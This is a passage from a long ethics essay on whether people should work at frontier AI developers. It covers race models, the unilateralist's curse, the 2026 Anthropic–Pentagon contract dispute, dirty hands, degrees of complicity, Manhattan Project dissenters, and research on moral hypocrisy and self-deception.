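A defender of the third company would object that all the developers in the model respond to the same incentives, so none can be truly more careful than the rest. A newcomer that kept to complete safety whatever its rivals did would remove the danger whenever it won, though it would win less often. The model also has only one race, with one winner and no government to set a minimum for s. Real developers release new models every few months and can see whether their rivals are keeping a promise, which makes agreements easier. Armstrong and colleagues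 suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together has a similar aim. A company that describes its rivals as reckless to justify its own speed makes such agreements harder.

### Is advanced AI inevitable?

The older chemist and the racing companies both assume that the work will go ahead whatever they do. People who assume this about AI often say that advanced AI is inevitable. Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the race model, has proposed a careful version of this claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

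The conjecture may well be true, but the replacement argument depends on a much stronger claim, that somebody else would build much the same system at about the same time, with no better safeguards. If a refusal delays a dangerous system by a year, what the delay achieves depends on how people use it. They might find a way to control the system or pass a law, or they might waste the year.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, criticised the premise that AI development is inevitable in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people have held back many technologies that looked valuable, including human cloning. She also doubted that countries developing AI are in an ordinary arms race, because even a selfish country does better by staying out if the winner's system is likely to kill everyone.

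Biological weapons are a closer precedent than cloning, because a cloned child gives nobody a military advantage. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, so somebody worse did carry on. But the replacement argument only works if taking a job keeps someone worse out of it, and an American chemist who had continued working on these weapons would not have prevented any Soviet chemist from being hired.

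AI has much greater commercial and military value than either of these technologies, which makes restraint harder. But training a frontier model takes so much money and specialised hardware that few organisations can do it, so a handful of decisions could slow the field considerably. Anthropic's postponement of its next model shows that a leading company can choose to wait, though not that its rivals will. Present evidence suggests that the pressure to build is strong, but it doesn't justify telling an individual engineer that her refusal makes no difference to when the technology arrives. Believing that AI development is inevitable also helps to make it so, because everyone who joins on the grounds that others won't stop gives other people the same reason to join.

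### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of several actors can carry out a harmful project alone, it can go ahead even when nobody is racing and nearly everyone thinks it unwise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that even when all the actors care only about the common good, somebody will act more often than is best if each follows her own judgement.

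Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly approving it. Each one holds back with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten actors each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly choosing a harmful act (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, if a laboratory finds that it alone wants to release a dangerous model, this is some evidence that it has misjudged the danger.

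The replacement argument makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose one of ten actors disapproves of an act but calculates a 61% chance that one of the other nine will do it. If she decides that she had better do it herself, she makes a likely harm certain, and each of the others can reason the same way.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks each actor to give some weight to the group's judgement. The EA Forum's entry on the curse lists three ways to do this. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, its members can deliberate before anyone acts, or they can make a norm of deferring to one another. If the ten actors vote and go ahead only when at least six approve, the chance of the harmful act falls from 65% to about 0.015%. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. Ten laboratories whose staff read the same papers and want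 the same prizes may all make the same mistake, in which case a vote would not prevent the harmful act.

Deference can also do harm when the group is wrong. Suppose it would be good to publish proof of a safety failure, but each of ten actors has only a 40% chance of recognising this. The chance that the proof is published is 99.4% if any actor can publish alone, but only about 17% if publication requires six votes.

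*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes this objection. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that, historically, universal conformity might not have done more good than harm, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It adds that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the wish to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow improvement.

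Readers of the essay replied that some of these cases fall outside the theory. Many of the officials who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they weren't judging only by the common good. Another reader suggested that people should think for themselves but act together. That seems a good rule for a laboratory deciding whether to release a model that nobody could withdraw afterwards, but it is a poor rule for an employee who wants to report a danger that her colleagues profit from hiding, because she would have to defer to those same colleagues.

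### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A dispute over military use of AI tested the replacement argument in practice in early 2026. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use across the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

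In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei refused to drop the safeguards. He argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. By his account, the department had threatened to stop using Claude, to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it remove the safeguards. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman responded that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

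Anthropic knew it could be replaced. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported before the deadline that Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with the department and that Google was close to one. Amodei offered to help the department switch smoothly to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

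OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", but refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models would run only in the cloud, under safety systems it controls, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It claimed that these terms gave more protection than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the department can change its own weapons policies whenever it wants, though he thought the contract seemed to bind it to current readings of surveillance law.

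OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the deal as a way to calm the conflict between the government and the industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said the company had been trying to "avoid a much worse outcome" but had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". His argument differs from the older chemist's because the worse outcome was an escalating fight with the government, which might end in the state taking over an AI company or forcing it to supply the military. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic.

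By the simplest calculation, Anthropic's refusal achieved little, since the department had a new supplier the same day. Outsiders can't tell whether the replacement was worse, because OpenAI has published only part of the contract and says that government rules prevent it from releasing the rest. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that Anthropic's classified models already had some of their usual safeguards removed, which left contract terms as the main protection. If so, signing without the two exceptions would have left Anthropic's models with very little protection, and OpenAI may have been the safer supplier. But if Gao is right, OpenAI gave the department roughly what Anthropic had refused to give it.

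The calculation also treats the replacement's behaviour as fixed, and in this case it changed. Many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, and a campaign was urging ChatGPT users to switch to Claude. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a clause that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially, one of Anthropic's chief worries. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, but the timing suggests that Anthropic's public refusal, and the reaction to it, helped to improve OpenAI's terms. Anthropic would not have had that effect if it had quietly let its contract lapse.

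More suppliers followed on 1 May, when the department announced agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) counts eight, including Oracle, and complains that the department has released no meaningful information about the limits in their contracts. With so many possible suppliers, one company's restrictions can't stop a use of AI from going ahead. If each of eight companies independently had a 30% chance of accepting a term they should all refuse, there would be a 94% chance that at least one accepted, so only a shared refusal or a law would reliably prevent that use.

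The principle of conformity is little help here because it doesn't specify which group to defer to. Deferring to the elected government would have meant signing, but deferring to other developers would have given Anthropic some support for refusing, since OpenAI says that several of them broadly share OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic was also not fully replaceable. Martin reports that in the weeks before the May agreements, Amodei met senior officials at the White House to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The Pentagon's technology chief still called the company a supply chain risk, but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment". A supplier of something nobody else can offer has more influence after refusing than George would.

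The refusal still led to penalties for Anthropic. In March the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a California judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge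 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). While the ruling stands, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, and any other supplier considering a refusal has to take that penalty into account.

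## Taking part in a project one thinks harmful

The safety researcher may believe that a developer is wrong to build what it is building, but that she would do more good working there than anywhere else. A calculation like George's could then favour taking the job, but it would not settle whether she would share the blame for what the company does.

### Conviction and responsibility

Max Weber's *Politics as Vocation* (1919), a lecture the German sociologist gave to students in Munich during a revolution, contrasts two ways of deciding how to act. Someone with an ethic of conviction (some translations say "ultimate ends") does what she believes is right and leaves the results to God. If they turn out badly, she blames the world or other people's stupidity. Weber's example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who only wants to keep the flame of protest alight and doesn't care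 if you prove that his protest will strengthen his enemies. Someone with an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of her actions, and has to allow for people's usual flaws.

In Weber's terms, an engineer who refuses to work for any frontier developer, whatever the consequences, acts on conviction, while a researcher who joins because she has thought about what would happen without her acts on responsibility. Weber wanted politicians to act on responsibility, because politics relies on force and nobody who uses force can keep their principles pure. He also noticed how easily people of conviction abandon their principles. They preach love against violence, then call for one last violent act to end all violence, much as officers told their men before every offensive that it would be the last. A developer that wants to win the race so that it can then slow everyone down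 makes the same kind of promise.

Yet Weber thought that no ethical theory could settle when a good end justifies a dangerous means. He suspected that nine in ten of those who proclaimed their convictions in 1919 were windbags, but he was moved when a mature person who felt responsible for the consequences reached a point where he said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Weber concluded that a politician needs both an ethic of conviction and an ethic of responsibility. He didn't say when a person reaches that point, so a researcher who joins a company she distrusts has to decide for herself whether she has reached it.

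### Doing right and being guilty

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In his milder example, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls votes. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters should hope he makes the deal, and that they want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. In the harsher example, a leader who campaigned against torture takes office during a colonial war. He orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows the location of bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day. Walzer holds that this may be the right thing to do, but that the leader is still guilty of a moral crime.

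This looks like a contradiction, since it makes the same act both right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes Kai Nielsen's version of the objection. Nielsen thinks the leader was right to choose the lesser of two evils. The leader will feel guilty, but that doesn't mean he is guilty. An absolutist avoids the contradiction by holding that torture is wrong even in this case, so the leader should have refused.

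Walzer bases his answer on how people behave when they break a moral rule for good reasons. If moral rules were only summaries of what has usually worked, someone who broke one after careful thought could be proud of it. But people usually offer excuses as well as justifications, and by making an excuse they admit a fault. When Hamlet tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind", he claims a good purpose without denying that he is being cruel. Some utilitarians reply that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer points out that a man who fully accepted this explanation would probably stop feeling guilty, since he would no longer have a reason to think he had done wrong.

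Walzer's example of the firing squad also fits large companies well. Some of the rifles may contain blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he has killed anyone. If the soldiers believe the execution is just, this is a harmless comfort. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, he didn't seriously believe the prisoner was innocent. A researcher who thinks her employer is endangering the world, and consoles herself that it would have managed without her, should ask how seriously she believes in the danger.

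All this shows that people treat justified rule-breakers as guilty, but Nielsen could accept that and still insist that people are mistaken. Walzer mentions in a footnote the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still owe reparations. The torture may have been the best option, but the lives saved do not cancel the tortured man's complaint. This idea keeps most of what Walzer wanted without the contradiction. It also implies that if the researcher helps to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, she owes them at least an honest account of how large she thinks the risk is, even if she was right to take the job.

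Walzer later came to allow dirty hands only in a "supreme emergency", when a community's survival is at stake, as he thought Britain's was when it bombed German cities early in the Second World War. The deal with the ward boss would no longer qualify. People who expect AI to threaten human survival may think their own case qualifies. But a company that builds frontier models to protect the world from other people's models adds to the danger, whereas Britain had not created the danger it was fighting.

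The researcher holds no public office, and Walzer wrote mainly about people who do. He accepted that private life can dirty people's hands too, and *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (Zaibert 2023) argues for detaching the problem from politics. But the researcher's situation is closer to one that the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein has described. Armed factions have exploited the food and medicine that aid agencies brought to refugee camps. The agencies could either leave and abandon people who were suffering, or stay and contribute to harm that others inflicted. Rubenstein says such agencies have "spattered hands", because they do not intentionally do the harm themselves.

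### Integrity or self-indulgence

One could object to Williams's defence of George's integrity by saying that George is self-indulgent, because he worries about his own purity while other people's lives are at stake.

Williams answered this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* by looking at what the person is thinking about. Someone who gives is self-indulgent if he is thinking about his own generosity rather than the other person's need. Likewise, someone who refuses to do something deserves the charge if he refuses because he cherishes a picture of himself as a person who would never do it, but not if he refuses because of what it would do to its victims. For Williams, a person shows integrity by acting on the concerns that are most deeply his own, not by acting from a separate motive of integrity.

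A researcher who refuses to join the company may be thinking about the people whose lives it is risking without asking them, or about herself. She can test this by asking whether she would refuse even a post in which she was certain to prevent a disaster. If she would, because she couldn't bear to see the company's name on her CV, she is thinking about herself. A researcher who accepts can also be thinking about herself, if she enjoys seeing herself as brave enough to do distasteful work. Walzer distrusted the politician who lies, sends others to their deaths and lets everyone know how heavy his heart is, because such a man "himself fixes the price he pays".

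Walzer said that a candidate who wants to win but won't dirty his hands should have stayed at home. He applied this only to people who had chosen to compete for power, and thought that everyone else probably has a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. By that standard, the researcher may refuse the job without apology, but if she accepts it, "I don't get involved in release decisions" is a poor excuse.

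### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give a way of judging how much blame someone bears for helping with another's wrong. A person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to the wrong and knows that it does. She doesn't need to share the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame she bears depends on four things:

blame = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility for contributing, extent of the contribution, shared purpose)

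According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a reader's summary of their book, a participant's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the project was wrong. The extent of her contribution depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the harm, and whether anyone could reverse it.

Suppose that the company does wrong by imposing a serious risk of catastrophe on everyone, and that both the safety researcher and an engineer who trains its models believe this. A plausible scoring might be:

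| Component | Safety researcher | Training engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Very high | Very high |
| Acts voluntarily | Yes, if she has other good offers | Yes, if he has other good offers |
| Knows the work contributes | Partly, since safety work can speed up adoption | Fully |
| Knows the project is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| How essential the contribution is | Low, unless a release depends on her approval | Low, if colleagues could cover for him |
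| Closeness to the harm | Usually distant | Close |
| Shares the purpose | Little | Often, if he wants the company to lead |

The researcher is complicit, but less so than the engineer. A colleague could replace either of them, which makes their contributions less essential and can lessen their blame, but doesn't remove it. The researcher's responsibility also grows with her influence. If the company won't release a model without her certification, she can stop a dangerous release, and she becomes essential to any release she approves.

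These scores don't determine whether she should take the job. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity remains wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. That resembles Walzer's view, except that someone else commits the main wrong.

### Leaving and protesting during the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late in 1944, at Los Alamos, he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left that December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

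When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who had been unable to leave Poland. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some scientists had stayed to find out whether the bomb would work, others because they thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

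Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, helped start the project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. He stayed and protested. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues, most of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard told colleagues that the petition was unlikely to change events but that scientists should put their moral objections on record. Edward Teller declined to circulate it at Los Alamos and told Szilard that no amount of protest would save their souls. Officials delayed the petition, and Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

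Neither man prevented the use of the bomb. Rotblat stopped contributing, but he couldn't undo the work he had already done, and because he kept his reasons secret, none of his colleagues could follow his example. Szilard's group kept working on the project but disowned its leaders' planned use of the bomb as publicly as secrecy allowed. The scientists who stayed and said nothing could have said that silence kept them on good terms with the people in charge. That is sometimes a real advantage, but it is only worth having if they eventually use it.

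Rotblat had joined on a condition that could be checked, and he left when it no longer held. Many people now join AI companies on the condition that a less careful developer would otherwise build the technology first. They are unlikely to learn, as Rotblat did, that their condition no longer holds, because some rival will nearly always still be at work. A researcher who wants to follow Rotblat therefore needs a condition that could fail in practice, such as "I will leave if the company releases a model that its own safety team has judged too dangerous".

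### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

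He joined Anthropic because he thought this might be the best way for him to help. He thinks Claude's character poses an increasingly important philosophical problem that suits his training, and he wanted to see how AI companies work after years of writing about them from a distance. He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier developer can set standards for the industry, share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing these things when they would badly damage its business.

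His decision doesn't depend on that belief about Anthropic. He writes that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but that particular work can more than offset this. He thinks people he knows are right to do safety work at institutions more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. He gives this as an intuition, and admits it remains an open question whether working for a harmful institution is permissible even when the results are good. The intuition fits Lepora and Goodin's scheme, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that endangering people without their consent violates a side constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when breaking it seems to bring better results.

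Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should stop, as it might if it followed the policy it wants every developer to follow. He thinks it shouldn't, because some rivals' statements suggest they would continue whatever the others did. But he thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Other people might take his work at Anthropic as an endorsement, so he published his disagreements with the company. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He would consider losing that freedom a strong reason to leave. Publishing his disagreements answers part of Walzer's complaint about private suffering, because readers can hold him to what he wrote.

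Commenters pressed Carlsmith about his Anthropic shares, and one argued that somebody who helps to evaluate Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation suggests that Anthropic should stop training or releasing it. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. Shares also bear on complicity, because they give an employee a reason to want the company to succeed commercially and so weaken the claim that a safety researcher doesn't share its purposes.

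### Resignations and a letter in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He didn't accuse the company of a specific wrong, so outsiders couldn't tell from the letter what Anthropic should change.

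Jacob Coxon's charge against his two former employers was more definite. His resignation, which Evan Hubinger answered in public, gave people more to discuss than Rotblat's could have, and the shares he gave up made his sincerity easier to believe. But leaving also meant he could no longer see what the company was doing.

In July, employees of AI companies followed Szilard's example by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the United States government. A law that slowed every American company would spare the signers the problem the ten reluctant chemists faced, because no firm would fall behind its American rivals by being the only one to stop. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, however, and someone who signs and then keeps training more capable models is still contributing to what she objects to. Her signature matters more if she is prepared to refuse some of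 that work when the government does nothing.

After OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, one online writer urged the company's employees to stay but stop doing good work, for example by ignoring bugs. Readers objected that this would deceive colleagues who relied on them, and that an engineer who thinks the company harmful can resign and earn a decent living elsewhere. Others defended openly doing no more than a contract requires, as trade unionists sometimes do, but opposed secret sabotage such as inserting hidden flaws into code. Secret obstruction is an especially bad choice for a safety researcher, because poor safety work makes the company's models more dangerous without making the company stop.

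### The call to stigmatise AI work

Some opponents of the industry want people to shame and ostracise anyone who works on advanced AI, including the safety staff, whose work they dismiss as public relations. They argue that moral judgements apply to people, so warnings about extinction sound insincere when those who give them stay on friendly terms with the people causing the risk. In their view, a decade of polite persuasion has failed, and so have the well-meaning people who joined the companies to improve them. They also think high pay keeps employees from acting on their doubts. They would welcome back anyone who resigned and told the public what the companies were doing.

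Critics who also regard the work as terrible have replied that it's better to condemn what someone does than to call her evil. They argue that calling her evil closes off conversation and makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually, and that using the word wrongly does her serious harm. In the same debate, an alignment researcher at OpenAI objected to comparisons with the Nazis, saying they made him less willing to talk to the people who held such views. He doubted that similar tactics had worked for animal rights campaigners. One of his critics answered that someone who sincerely believes AI work may kill everyone can hardly describe it mildly.

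Neither side has much evidence about what stigma would do to AI companies. It could make recruitment harder, which would slow the companies if enough people refused to join. But shame affects people with scruples most, so it might drive away the safety researchers first and leave their jobs to people with fewer scruples. Stigmatizing everyone at a company also ignores the differences that Lepora and Goodin measure, since it means treating a researcher who publishes evidence of danger and an executive who overrules her as equally guilty. Critics could avoid this by condemning particular acts, such as releasing a model against the safety team's advice, and by saying what an employee who took part should do to put it right.

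## How people who think themselves good misjudge their own motives

People who want to shame AI workers say that high pay keeps those workers from acting on their doubts, but wanting to be well thought of can also distort their judgment. A safety researcher who refused shares and lived on a student's income could still misjudge her work for that reason.

In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Wei Dai argues that doing good and appearing to do good can call for different treatment of risks, especially the risk of doing great harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher proposes a project with a 50% chance of making AI safer, which is worth +10, and a 5% chance of leaking a dangerous method, which is worth −40. The expected value is 5 − 2 = +3. If she doesn't mention the possible leak, her audience values the project at +5 and admires her more. Suppose also that better security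 would cut the chance of a leak to 1%, raising the expected value to 5 − 0.4 = +4.6. If she cared only about doing good, she would accept the delay from adding security as long as it reduced the project's value by less than 1.6. But an audience unaware of the risk would value the project at +5 with or without the security, so she wouldn't bother adding it if she cared only about appearances.

Most people want both to do good and to be seen as doing good. Wei Dai argues that this tempts them to tell others, and perhaps themselves, that their work is less likely to do harm than it is, because fully admitting the risk would often mean admitting that they do less good than they seem to. He doesn't think a community can solve this by waiting for results before it honours anyone, since people need encouragement and influence while they are still working.

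People also have a reason to hide mixed motives. *Tainted altruism* reports a successful replication, with 501 Americans, of experiments in which observers approved less of someone with both charitable and commercial aims than of someone with only commercial ones. If a researcher honestly told her friends that she wanted to prevent a catastrophe and also to be rich and respected, they might think worse of her.

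### When friends admire caution

Some readers of Wei Dai's post thought he had the direction of the bias wrong. One claimed that people who care about status in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, now worry more about risks than others do. The reader thought this was especially true since the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major donor to the movement who went to prison for fraud. In this reader's view, people who sound worried get more respect and funding, so many try to avoid failures that would make them look bad instead of doing as much good as they can. The online essay *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* disputes a different premise, that altruism earns status at all. It argues that someone who gives away a lot of money has less to spend on impressing people, and that the most efficient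 charities can look weird to outsiders.

These objections don't refute the mechanism, but they make it harder to tell which way it biases people. If the researcher's friends admire caution, she may exaggerate the risks of taking the job and overlook the risk of leaving it to someone careless. If her friends already work at the company, she may do the opposite. We can therefore use Wei Dai's argument to predict her error only if we know whose admiration she wants. He also gave little evidence for it. He included no examples of people hiding risks, and explained in a comment that he had deleted one because he didn't want to single out the person or damage their relationship.

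Another reader argued that people have done some of the worst things in history while sincerely pursuing what they valued. Many cultures have taught that heretics deserve eternal torture, and many people have thought this was right. The reader suggested that some supporters of China's Cultural Revolution might have gone ahead even if they had foreseen the deaths, because they cared more about moral purity. Wei Dai replied that such values probably come largely from competition for status, though he wasn't sure. The reader pointed to believers who asked in private diaries whether they themselves deserved hell, which is hard to explain as an attempt to gain status. Wei Dai accepted that he had been writing about people with more reasonable goals. If the researcher sincerely believed that a few wise people should decide humanity's future, she could examine her motives for years and find nothing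 wrong with them, because her mistake would be in the goal.

Wei Dai advises altruists to keep asking which risks they are overlooking or playing down. He published a list of such risks in his own work, writing about neglected ideas: he might be wrong, readers might take an idea too far, or an idea might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. He might also raise an idea first, neglect it, and so delay someone who would have pursued it harder, a risk for which he admitted he had no remedy. A commenter warned that people who publicly ask for such criticism mostly regret it. Because few others ask, readers conclude that the project is unusually risky, when it may only have been examined more closely than most.

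### Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

People sometimes hide a risk from themselves as well as from their audience, even though they need to know about it to avoid it. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection may have favoured self-deception when it helps people deceive others, and he and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea at length in 2011. A liar may give himself away by his nerves or by the effort of keeping his story straight. Someone who believes his own falsehood has neither problem, and if others find him out, he can plead an honest mistake.

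Critics have asked whether liars need to deceive themselves to be believed. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well and could question them. Critics also object that a false belief can harm the person who holds it, and that much apparent self-deception may be ordinary error by people who have no hidden knowledge of the truth.

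Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of the theory in 2019 in two experiments with 688 people. After everyone had taken a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, this half were more overconfident in their private estimates than the rest. Raising people's confidence with imperfect feedback on their results also made them more persuasive. This is good evidence that the prospect of persuading someone changes what people privately believe, although it can't show that self-deception evolved for that purpose.

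If the researcher expects to reassure officials or recruits about her employer, she may come to believe the reassurance before she gives it. This is a guess, because the experiment dealt with test scores and a short conversation, while she would be judging a possible catastrophe over several years.

### The coin in Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent years studying what he called moral hypocrisy. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he defines its goal as appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. He argues that people fully reach this goal only if they also deceive themselves.

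The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes an experiment in which each participant privately assigned one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger, who would think chance had decided. One task earned tickets for a $30 raffle, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Of 20 participants, 16 took the raffle task, though only one of the 16 said this was the morally right thing to do.

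Batson told another 20 people that most participants thought a coin flip was fairest, and provided a coin. Ten of them flipped it, and nine of those ten then took the good task. With a fair coin, nine or more wins in ten flips would happen about 1% of the time. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the good task. Yet the flippers rated the morality of what they had done at 7.30 on a nine-point scale, while those who didn't flip rated their own actions at 4.00.

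In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson, Thompson and colleagues labelled the sides of the coin in case the flippers had been confused about which side meant what. Of 28 people who flipped the labelled coin, 24 took the good task, which would happen by luck about once in 11,000 tries. In a later study, Batson secretly watched the flips. The 16 people who lost the toss or fiddled it rated their conduct at 5.56, compared with 7.45 for those who won fairly and 3.89 for those who took the good task without flipping the coin.

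Batson and colleagues considered two ways people might act unfairly and still think themselves good. A person can see her unfair act as fair, or she can avoid comparing it with her own standards. The labelled coin made the first hard to do. To test the second, they put a mirror in front of some participants, on the theory that seeing themselves would make the comparison harder to avoid. Half of the coin flippers who faced the mirror took the good task, as expected by chance, compared with 85% of the other flippers. But only 23 people flipped a coin in that experiment, so each percentage is based on about a dozen people.

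In a 2008 experiment, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled books from school, according to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. The researchers took this as a sign that moral reminders reduce cheating. But 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 people and could not reproduce the effect, according to Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018), so a frontier developer probably can't keep its staff honest by posting its values on the wall.

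The finding that people cheat with the coin has held up better. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online experiments in which 1,151 people divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and a partner. In the two experiments where people flipped their own coins, 68% and 69% of the flippers reported a result that gave them the short task. If half of the tosses really went against the flipper, nearly four in ten of the losers took the short task anyway, but most losers in these larger samples kept to the result.

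It is less clear whether the cheats deceive themselves. *Moral hypocrisy* (2014) reports three studies with 256 people, who would let a coin decide their payment only if they could fudge the result. That looks like conscious planning. But when Batson let participants choose who would flip, 80% of those who used a coin asked the experimenter to do it, which nobody who planned to cheat would do. Perhaps many people flip honestly, hoping to win, and look for an excuse only after they lose. A related experiment found that people judged their own unfair choices more leniently than other people's, but it doesn't help settle the question because a 2024 replication failed, according to *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

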